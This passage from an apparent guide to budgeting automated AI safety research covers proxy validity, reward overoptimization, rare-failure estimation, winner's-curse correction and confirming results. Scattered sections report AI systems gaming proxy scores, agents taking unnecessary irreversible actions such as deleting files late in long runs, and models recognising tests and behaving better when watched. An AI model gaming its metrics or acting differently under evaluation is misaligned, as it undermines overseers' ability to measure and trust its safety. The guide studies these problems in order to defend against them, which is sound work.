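| 0.5 to 0.6 | about 175 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | about 107 |

These figures assume a normal distribution. If real gains stay proportional to proxy gains, the rise from 0.5 to 0.6 would match about 100 tests under the exponential distribution used earlier and about 75 under the power law.

### The same argument in drug discovery

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used this reasoning to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It rose even though, over part of that period, chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year and the cost of testing each compound fell tenfold.

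In their model, each candidate drug has a score on a laboratory test and a second, unknown score for how well it would do in patients. The two scores are jointly normal, and their correlation is the test's predictive validity. The company develops every candidate above a threshold on the first score, and a candidate is good if it exceeds a threshold on the second. The outcome is the share of developed candidates that are good:

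share good = P(passes the test and is good) ÷ P(passes the test)

Testing more candidates lets the company set a stricter threshold. Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they studied, raising validity by 0.1 improved this share more than testing ten times as many candidates. Here is what the model gives when one candidate in 100 is good:

| Candidates tested for each one developed | Share good at validity 0.5 | Share good at validity 0.6 |
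|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 52% |

At 100 candidates, a tenfold increase in volume helps more than an extra 0.1 of validity. The two help equally at about 1,000 candidates, and validity helps more beyond that. Drug companies screen at the high end of this range, while the safety searches described earlier tested between 40 and a few hundred methods. The claim that 0.1 of validity is worth ten times the volume therefore overstates the value of validity for a safety team. At 50 tests, an extra 0.1 is worth about 3.5 times the volume if the team keeps the single best idea.

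The analogy is weaker in two other ways. A drug company eventually learns whether regulators approved its drug, but nobody finds out for certain whether a training method made a model honest with all its users. A research agent that reads its scores can also find ways to raise them, while a molecule can't adapt to the test.

Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that costs rose because good laboratory models led to good treatments, so researchers moved on to diseases that lacked good models. This explanation may carry over better to automated safety research, which also starts with the problems that already have benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that validity held for concrete harms but failed substantially for harms that depend on norms or context.

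### Improving the measure as a third use of the budget

The team can also spend money on improving the measure, for example by writing more realistic test cases, correcting a judge that makes systematic mistakes, or adding benchmarks. In the next table, the team moves part of the $6,000 from the search to the measure. The last column shows the validity the measure must reach, up from 0.5, for the team to break even.

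| Spent on the measure | Left for the search | Expected proxy gain | Validity needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6,000 | 2.28 | 0.50 |
| $2,000 | $4,000 | 2.14 | 0.53 |
| $3,000 | $3,000 | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| $4,500 | $1,500 | 1.77 | 0.64 |

Halving the search lowers the expected proxy gain by only about a tenth, because the last ideas and tests add little. If $2,000 could raise validity to 0.6, the expected real gain would rise from 1.14 to 1.29.

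A second benchmark helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each has a validity of 0.5. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two scores has a validity of 0.63. If the benchmarks are so alike that their scores correlate at 0.8, the average has a validity of only 0.53.

Suppose the second benchmark also doubles the price of a test to $120. The expected proxy gain in the $6,000 search then falls to about 2.11, so the benchmark is worth buying only if it raises validity above 0.54. The benchmark with unrelated errors easily does, but the near-copy doesn't. Scannell and Bosley similarly found that in drug research, adding a test that closely tracked an earlier one but poorly tracked results in patients could even make decisions worse.

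An average score can also hide worse results on some cases. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes how a candidate can score higher overall by improving results on easy cases while worsening them on difficult ones. Checking the parts of the score requires no further test runs.

### How validity falls as the search pushes harder

So far we have treated validity as fixed, but in practice it tends to fall as the search selects more strongly on the proxy. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a traffic example. With ordinary drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times, but a controller that optimised for average speed did worse on the real goal than typical human drivers.

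The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a model that scores answers by how much people would like them. Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and used the small ones to pick the best of n answers. The large model's score first rose with n and then fell. Its gain followed

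real gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1) ÷ n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing the best of six answers gives a gain of about 0.75. The gain peaks at 1 with the best of 150 answers and falls back to 0.75 with the best of 22,000. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to results with up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted results for up to 60,000.

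Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to strong selection reaching answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a reward model trained where longer answers were better will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Ordinary error can't explain the fall, because if the proxy equaled the real score plus independent, normally distributed error, real gains would be a constant share of proxy gains however strong the selection.

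*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model trained to answer medical questions with rewards based on a checklist. The model's score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while its checklist score kept rising, to 72%.

Research agents can encounter this problem through selection alone. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents wrote programs to find patterns in DNA, and a small synthetic benchmark served as a proxy for a fuller one. The two scores agreed for most programs but diverged among those that scored highest on the small benchmark. This happened even among programs that the agents had written in one attempt, without seeing a score.

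Using feedback from a proxy makes the measured gains less reliable. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) measures how much of a proxy gain survives an independent audit. On average, 93% of the gain survived for 12 changes already known to work, and 11% survived for eight designed to raise only the proxy. A search that chose changes without using earlier results kept 74% to 81% of its gains, while a loop that learned from its scores kept less. Feedback helped Si and colleagues' agents find better ideas, so a team has to weigh that benefit against the loss of validity.

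New judgements from the real standard allow a longer search. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter judge. The best achievable gain rose almost linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, so the returns diminish quickly. In their theory, the number of candidates can grow at most roughly in proportion to M before selection starts favouring candidates that the proxy overrates.

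A team would like to predict the turning point before it spends the money. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) estimates two numbers from a small set of items that people have rated several times. The first is proportional to the correlation between the proxy and the ratings. The second measures whether the relationship bends among high scorers, so two proxies with the same correlation can have different forecasts. The forecasts beat those based on correlation alone, but the paper checks them only for selection weaker than choosing the better of two items. A team can use them to detect that the relationship is already bending, but not to decide whether to test 50 ideas or 500.

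Agents differ in whether they notice that a metric is only a proxy. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an agent improving a search system never questioned its metric, even when the researchers reported several metrics and explained what each was for. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), several gains on an internal benchmark failed to carry over to an external one. The system then began to look for changes that could lower the internal score while raising the external one, which it could do only because it had both measures.

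### Why rare, extreme errors are worse

The size of the largest errors matters as well as the average error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as the real value plus an independent error. If the error has a light tail, as in a normal distribution, selecting for higher scores keeps raising the real value, provided the real value has no upper limit. If the error has a heavier tail than the real value, extremely high scores almost always come from extreme errors, so selecting for higher scores eventually becomes no better than picking at random.

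A finite search shows the same effect. Suppose quality and ordinary error both have a standard deviation of 1, but one idea in 100 exploits the benchmark and scores 10 regardless of its quality. Across all ideas, validity is 0.57, which looks respectable. The table compares this proxy with one that has the same validity but only normal error.

| Ideas tested | Real gain, normal error | Real gain, one exploit in 100 |
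|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.44 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 1.58 | 0.26 |

With 200 ideas, there is an 87% chance that at least one is an exploit, in which case an exploit is selected. A team that went from testing 50 ideas to 100 would lose a third of its real gain. If it instead kept to 50 and found and closed half of the exploits, its real gain would be 1.24.

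A high correlation between the proxy and real value does little to rule this out. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calculates that under one kind of heavy-tailed error, safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) points out that the result also depends on whether large errors tend to occur where real value is low.

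Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in the two open reward models they examined, which suggests light-tailed errors. This is mildly reassuring for 2024 reward models, but a research agent can write code and change training data, so it has many more ways to produce an extreme score. A team can limit the damage by reading the method behind any score far above the rest before letting the agent build on that method.

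### Failures too rare to see

A benchmark can have no validity for the worst failures because none of them occurs during the test. If a model fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1 in 100. Bounding it at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, as mentioned earlier. If one method fails in 1 in 10,000 trials and another fails half as often, a team needs about 470,000 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a tenth of a cent per grade, grading costs $30 for the bound and $940 for the comparison. If each trial took eight hours on an H200 at Nebius' price, the bound alone would cost $1.3 million.

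The trials also have to resemble real use. Repeating 100 questions 300 times each gives 30,000 answers but covers only 100 questions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that harmless rewording could change a failure rate by several orders of magnitude (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

Three recent approaches get more information from each trial. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each question produces the bad behaviour, even if that probability is tiny, then extrapolates from the riskiest questions in a small set to the riskiest in a large one. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a failure probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 0.1%. The negative logarithm of the probability has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further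 tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 questions about dangerous substances to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider set of tests of the riskiest question, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The method assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the real ones, which a safety team can rarely guarantee.

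Angell and colleagues make the failure more common, then correct the estimate for this. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sample its answers, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated rate is 100 ÷ 500 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids needing an unsafe version by repeatedly moving samples to partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the failure.

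These estimates can change which method looks best. In Angell and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful questions with one answer per question. After 10,000 answers per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions, and Qwen to 64%.

Applying this to every idea would still take a lot of compute, because 500 samples for each of 100 questions is 50,000 answers per trained model. A team could apply it only to shortlisted ideas. It should also check the grader, because if real failures occur in 1 in 10,000 answers, a grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe answers will produce about ten false alarms for each real failure.

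### Failures late in long tasks

Short tests can miss failures that are fairly common in long tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports an audit of long agent runs that found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Many came late in a run, when the agent was running out of room in its context (the text it can take into account at once) and deleted files or freed resources to keep going. A simple text search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, and the benchmark counted some runs with unsafe actions as successes.

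Short tests don't create those conditions. One earlier agent-safety benchmark averages five turns per case, according to *AgentDoG2* (2026). *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes another failure that takes time to develop. When an agent summarises its earlier work to save space, it may drop a safety rule given at the start of the task because nothing since has made the rule relevant.

Running every idea through full-length tasks would leave money for very few ideas. A team could instead save the state of a run when a risky situation arises and restart from there. Suppose 2% of eight-hour runs reach such a situation, and the agent then breaks a rule 5% of the time, for an overall rate of 1 in 1,000. A team doing 300 full runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no violations. But those runs would include about six risky situations, and restarting from each one 100 times, for ten minutes each time,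 would produce about 30 violations in total and take 100 extra hours. The estimate would still be based on only six situations, so the team should use restarts to compare methods and be cautious about the absolute rate.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.7's system card, which reports that the model said it was being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the test.

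The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and in one episode the model decided it was in a test and still acted unsafely. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites stronger evidence from Anthropic, which suppressed statements about being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model sometimes misbehaved more. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments on open models where adding or removing such statements had little effect on the answers.

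Some ideas can score well in a search because they make the model recognise tests more often. Suppose the model really does act unsafely 24% of the time when it recognises a test and 39% when it doesn't. A training method that increased recognition from 20% of tests to 60% would cut the measured rate from 36% to 30% without making the model safer in use. OpenAI's training against covert misbehaviour may have had some of this effect, since *The Evaluation Differential* notes that it reduced the misbehaviour and also made models more aware of their situation.

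A team can record how often each trained model mentions being tested and distrust any gain that comes with more of these mentions. This check catches only what the model writes down. Building test cases from real user sessions is a more thorough fix, and it belongs in the budget for improving the measure.

### Estimating validity and recalculating the plan

A team can estimate validity the same way it measures its judge's correlation, again on a random sample of ideas. The proxy replaces the judge's scores, and an audit that takes more resources but is closer to real use replaces the test results. The proxy and the audit should use different questions and judges. Since both are noisy, the team should repeat some scores on each to estimate a and b, the shares of variance in the proxy and the audit that are not noise, and divide the measured correlation by √(a × b). It can then calculate a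 95% range for the result and recalculate the plan at both ends.

If the measured correlation between the proxy and the audit is 0.36 and noise makes up 20% of the variance in each, the proxy's corrected validity against the audit is 0.36 ÷ 0.8 = 0.45. If the audit's validity against the real property is 0.8, and the proxy tracks that property only through what the audit measures, the proxy's validity against the real property is 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36.

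The ranges are wide. These are for a measured correlation of 0.5, before any correction for noise:

| Ideas audited | 95% range |
|---|---|
| 12 | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

Twelve audits are too few to estimate one proxy's validity precisely, but they can help a team choose between two proxies. Suppose one benchmark has a validity of 0.3 and another 0.6, and the team doesn't know which is which. If it audits 12 models it has already trained, at $100 each, it has roughly an 80% chance of picking the better benchmark, which raises expected validity from 0.45 to 0.54. Taking the $1,200 from the search lowers the expected proxy gain from 2.28 to 2.20, but the expected real gain still rises from 1.03 to 1.18.

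Past projects can supply more data. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) recommends removing noise from old results before comparing them and shows that the best proxy depends on the size of the new test. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026), however, reports that in 262 product experiments with 69 possible proxies, removing the error that each proxy shared with the long-term measure made the ranking of proxies worse. A team might therefore use the uncorrected correlation to choose between proxies and the corrected one to calculate the plan.

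Because the proxy is less valid among the highest scorers, the team should also audit the current leaders and exclude them when estimating the correlation. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a similar check on systems that answer chat questions. It learns how a cheap judge's scores relate to expensive labels, then tests whether that relationship holds for each new system. With expensive labels for 5% of the answers, it ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the usual cost. The check also flagged a deliberately unhelpful system that the cheap judge had overrated.

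If the leading ideas' audit results fall well below what their proxy scores predict, more tests on the same proxy will mostly find more ideas that score well on the proxy but poorly in the audit. The team should then pause the search and use the next part of the budget to improve the proxy. If the audit results match the prediction but the proxy's validity is still low, the break-even table shows how much validity would have to improve to justify doing the same.

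## Reserve budget to confirm the winner

Even when a proxy is valid, the winner of a search is usually worse than its score suggests, because picking the top score favours methods that were lucky as well as methods that are good. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for companies that rank projects by estimated value. It affects research agents in the same way, and the remedy is to reserve some compute for testing the winner again.

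### Why the top score is too high

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that the top-scoring method's score tends to overestimate its true quality, even when the tests are unbiased. The top scorer scores at least as high as the truly best method, and its true quality is no higher. Its overestimate (score minus true quality) is therefore at least as large as the best method's. With unbiased tests, the best method's overestimate averages zero, so the top scorer's averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the team always picks the best method.

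The effect is largest when the options are close. With three equally good options, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of noise on average. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is still 0.54, according to the corrected figures that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. Their original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.

If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the overestimate follows from the earlier budget formulas, where s is the noise in standard deviations of quality and m(n) is the expected best of n standard normal values. The top score averages m(n) × √(1 + s²), and only a share 1 ÷ (1 + s²) of that is quality. The rest is luck:

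expected overestimate = m(n) × s² ÷ √(1 + s²)

With 150 methods, m(n) is 2.65. If the noise is as large as the spread in quality, the winner's score averages 3.75 but its true quality averages 1.87, so half of its apparent advantage is luck.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tests a version of this model on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that score better. When the models scored each rewrite on 16 questions, the measured gains for the first rewrites they kept were too high by 9.1 percentage points on average. The formula predicted 9.0, but its predictions for individual tasks were off by several points.

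### Correcting the score by shrinkage

A team can correct the winner's score by moving it towards the average score of all the methods, which statisticians call shrinkage. If each method has r runs, then

corrected estimate = average + (winner's score − average) × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + noise variance ÷ r)

In the example, this correction reduces 3.75 to 1.87. It can also change which method wins if some have more runs than others. With the same variances and an average of zero, a method that scored 3.0 in its only run has a corrected estimate of 1.5. A method that averaged 2.5 over four runs has a corrected estimate of 2.0, so it is the better choice.

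The formula can correct scores too much or too little if quality isn't normally distributed. Suppose 5% of methods break the model and score about 10 lower than the rest, which have the usual spread. The broken methods raise the measured variance of quality to 5.75, so the formula lowers high scores too little. It would correct a score of 3.5 to 2.9, when the right answer is about 1.75. Hu and Tang saw a similar pattern, in which occasional disastrous rewrites made the normal formula correct too little.

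Rare breakthroughs cause the opposite error. If one method in 100 has an effect five times the noise and the rest have none, the formula lowers a score of 5 to about 1. But a method with no effect almost never scores that high, so the winner is almost certainly a breakthrough with an effect of about 5.

Shrinkage also can't remove an error that all the methods share. If the untrained model scored low by chance, every method's improvement over it will look too large, and so will the average improvement. In 151 of Hu and Tang's runs with 16 questions, shrinkage removed most of the overall bias, but the average error for individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. A team can use the formula to plan a search, but it needs new tests before relying on the winner.

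### More ideas and more attempts

Generating more ideas raises the top score faster than the top quality. This table again assumes that noise is as large as the spread in quality:

| Methods, each tested once | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 3.75 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Increasing the number of methods from 150 to 1,000 raises the score by 0.83 but the quality by only 0.42. The extra ideas may still be worth the compute, but a team that judges the search by its leaderboard will think it gained about twice as much as it did.

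Repeated runs have a similar effect if the leaderboard keeps only the best one. An agent that runs one unchanged method ten times and keeps the best score raises that score by 1.54 standard deviations of noise without improving the method, which is why some of Chen and colleagues' agents resubmitted old models. If an agent runs each of 150 methods four times and keeps each method's best run, the winner scores about 4.3, but its true quality is about 2.2. If the agent averages the four runs instead, it uses the same compute, and the winner scores 2.96 and has a true quality of 2.37. The leaderboard should therefore show averages.

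### How a reused test set leaks into the search

Some of the luck comes from the questions rather than the training run. A method may happen to suit the 200 questions in a benchmark, and retraining it with a new random seed won't reveal this if the questions stay the same. An agent that sees its scores can also fit its method more closely to those questions, because each score gives it a little information about them.

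Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing held-out data can inflate a result. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin flip. No method can predict such labels correctly more than 50% of the time. The simulated analyst kept the measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. It appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, because the analyst had already used the held-out set to choose the measurements.

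Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out set. For each submission, it works as follows:

1. It compares the score on the training set with the score on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
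4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The number of submissions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

The guarantee is hard to use for a safety search. For 150 submissions, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 5.8 million held-out questions for each overfit result that the budget allows. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these values for direct use, and their own experiment used much looser settings. An agent that submits hundreds of methods tuned to its practice questions could use up the budget of overfit results early. Thresholdout also needs practice questions from the same source as the held-out ones, and a small safety benchmark may not have enough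 questions for both sets.

A simpler option is to tell the agent only whether each submission beat the best one so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tried this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* with research agents on eight machine learning tasks, and the agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 questions, the general form of their guarantee limits the error to 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. With 200 questions, the limits are about 12 and 23 points, which are too wide to be useful.

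Agents that saw full scores barely overfit in that study either. Test set size may explain why Hu and Tang's results seem to conflict with this. Most of Bertran and colleagues' tasks had 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples. Hu and Tang's final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 with 256. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks averaged around 200 examples, so errors of a few points seem more likely there than errors of 20.

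Unreliable scoring can also look like overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built an agent for machine learning competitions. When the agent measured its own progress on test sets that kept changing, its average percentile rank stalled, at 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With fixed, hidden test sets, its rank rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Using a separate untouched set to choose the final entry made little further difference, so they attribute the stall to noisy evaluation rather than memorised data. Fixing and hiding the test sets is therefore worthwhile even for a team that also keeps an untouched set.

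### The confirmation procedure

Before the search begins, a team should decide how much to spend on confirmation, because at the end there will always be another promising idea to try. In the $6,000 example, setting aside $600 for ten more tests lowers the winner's expected quality only slightly, from 2.28 to about 2.25.

1. Before the search, set aside the money and a set of questions that neither the agent nor the leaderboard will use. Write down how many runs each finalist will get and what result would confirm it.
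2. When the search ends, choose a shortlist and freeze a written description of each method, including its data and settings.
3. Give each description to a fresh agent that has no access to the search's scores, code or test questions. Have it rebuild the method and train with new random seeds.
4. Score the rebuilt models and the untrained model on the untouched questions, and choose a winner.
5. Test that winner on a larger model, again with more than one seed. The best method on small models may do little on the models that people will use.

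Rebuilding a method from a short description removes gains that depend on the validation data. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents direct access to that data and told them to maximise their scores by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. When fresh agents rebuilt the methods from descriptions of at most 128 tokens, they failed to reproduce the scores at all 38 of those checkpoints and at six of the other 64. In the ordinary searches, 32 tokens were enough to match the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints, so a short description usually preserves a real improvement.

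Testing on questions the search did not use removes the bias but leaves noise. Hu and Tang compared the starting and final instructions on 64 new questions, using a tenth of the nominal budget of a search with 16 questions. This reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains. They estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

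If the team uses the untouched questions to choose among the finalists, it can't use the same scores to report the winner's quality, because the winner will again be partly lucky. It can instead choose with half the questions and report results on the other half. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) freezes the shortlist and repeats this split many times, so that every question can help with both tasks. The method also gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the choice, but it estimates the performance of the whole selection rule rather than of one particular winner.

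The evidence supports confirming the winner at the end rather than confirming each change along the way. Hu and Tang tried choosing each change with half of the questions and keeping it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole searches with 16 questions, this method finished 1.6 points below keeping the best scorer, a difference within the noise. Splitting a small set of questions at every step makes each decision less reliable.

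### Ten repeats of one method or two repeats of five

Suppose a search has tested 150 methods once each, with noise as large as the spread in quality, and the team has enough compute left for ten more tests. After shrinkage, the top five methods have expected qualities of about 1.87, 1.62, 1.49, 1.40 and 1.32. Each estimate is uncertain by about 0.7, so there is a good chance that the leader is not the best of the five.

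| Use of the ten tests | Expected quality of the method adopted | Accuracy of its new average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test the leader ten times and adopt it regardless | 1.87 | Unbiased, standard error 0.32 |
| Test the top five once each, then the new leader five more times | 2.11 | Last five runs unbiased, standard error 0.45 |
| Test the top five twice each | 2.20 | About 0.5 too high |

Ten repeats measure the leader well, but they can't improve the outcome if the team will adopt the leader anyway. If the team would switch to the runner-up after a bad result, expected quality rises from 1.87 to about 2.04. Testing all five methods twice raises it to 2.20, because any of the other four could overtake the leader. At $2,000 per standard deviation of quality, the increase from 1.87 to 2.20 is worth about $660, and ten tests on Chen and colleagues' small models would cost at most $54.

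The new scores in the last row are too high because the team picks the method whose retests went well. Applying the shrinkage formula to all three of the chosen method's scores corrects this if the normal model holds. A team that needs a figure that doesn't depend on that assumption should use the middle plan and report only the last five runs.

Repeating the leader makes more sense when it is far ahead, since the other finalists then have little chance of overtaking it, or when the next step is expensive. A week-long search on the 72-billion-parameter model cost about $80,000 in GPU time and inference, so a team might want a precise estimate of a method's benefit before spending that much.

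### Sizing a check for side effects

Confirmation must also show that the winner hasn't damaged something else, such as the model's ability to follow instructions. This check needs enough questions to detect the smallest loss the team would refuse to accept. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects a loss of a given size.

The most efficient check gives both models the same questions. Let L be the loss in accuracy that matters, and d the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm,

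questions needed ≈ 6.2 × (d − L²) ÷ L²

The 6.2 is (1.645 + 0.842)², from the normal distribution's values for 5% and 80%.

| Loss that matters | Models differ on 10% of questions | Models differ on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60 | 120 |
| 5 points | 240 | 490 |
| 3 points | 680 | 1,370 |
| 1 point | 6,200 | 12,400 |

The per-question variances for Hu and Tang's instruction rewrites were between 0.03 and 0.2, so these columns cover a realistic range. A team can measure d on its own models with a few hundred questions, then calculate how many more it needs.

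A pass means almost nothing if the check uses too few questions. Suppose a team will not accept a 3-point loss but uses only 250 questions, and the models differ on 20% of them. If the team rejects a method only when the drop is statistically significant, it will catch a 3-point loss 28% of the time. If half of all methods cause that loss and the rest cause none, 72% of the harmful methods will pass, as will 95% of the harmless ones. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a method is harmful only from 50% to 43%. The ability check in Chen and colleagues' study had this weakness.

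A safer rule is to pass a method only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its loss is below the limit. With 250 questions, that bound is about 4.7 points above the measured loss, so a method with a measured loss of 1 point could have a true loss of 5.7 points and would fail a 3-point limit. When the check is small, this rule also rejects most harmless methods. Only 28% of them would pass with 250 questions, and raising that to 80% would take 1,370 questions.

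If the team doesn't have the budget for enough questions, it should report the bound on the loss instead of a pass. The person deciding on deployment learns much more from "We can't rule out a loss of 5.7 points" than from "no significant loss".

Related questions give less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. In simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), ignoring groups of related questions made the standard error 1.4 to 2.1 times too small. A team would need about two to four times as many questions to reach the precision that the smaller standard error implied. The team should also check models from several seeds, because adding questions doesn't measure how much the side effect varies between training runs.

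Running many comparisons creates false alarms. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and found at least one apparently significant difference in 19% of trials. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, brought this down to 4%. In real results from six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did after it. *evalci* (2026) reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours on one public leaderboard were not significant after correction.

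A team should apply such a correction when it claims that a method beats several others, but it can be dangerous in a check for side effects. If the team tests five abilities for significant drops and corrects for all five tests, the chance of catching a 3-point loss with 1,370 questions falls from 80% to 56%. It is safer to require a method to show that its loss is acceptable on every ability. The chance of passing a method with an unacceptable loss then stays at or below 5% without correction, although harmless methods will fail more often as the number of checks grows.

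## Spend human review where no experiment settles the question

A method can pass every check in the confirmation procedure and still leave open whether the model is safe to release. Someone has to judge whether the benchmarks covered the right behaviour, whether the audit was realistic and how much risk remains. That judgement usually takes the form of a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. No training run can score a safety case. People who can tell a good argument from a bad one have to evaluate it, so a team has to budget their hours as well as its compute.

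### What counts as feedback

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | Example in AI safety | What counts as feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A number to improve | Making a model less sycophantic | Whether the score improved |
| Ordinary empirical science | Finding out how a model produces a false answer | Whether the explanation fits the data and predicts new results |
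| Conceptual research | Identifying a new threat, or judging a safety case | Thinking and arguing |

Chen and colleagues' searches for training methods belong in the top row. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the middle row too, because people have a good record of evaluating empirical science. Experiments and mathematical checks eventually expose most wrong ideas. The record is weaker in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism, where experts keep disagreeing.

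The division depends on what evidence is available when someone has to decide, not on how original the idea is. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as ordinary science because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. A forecast about future AI systems can also be checked eventually, but too late to inform the decision.

A safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. But conceptual questions can become testable. Researchers could once only argue about whether models would deceive their trainers, and they can now test parts of that question. Before a team asks reviewers to judge a question, it should check whether an experiment that takes little compute could answer it.

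### How honest agents could produce a misleading safety case

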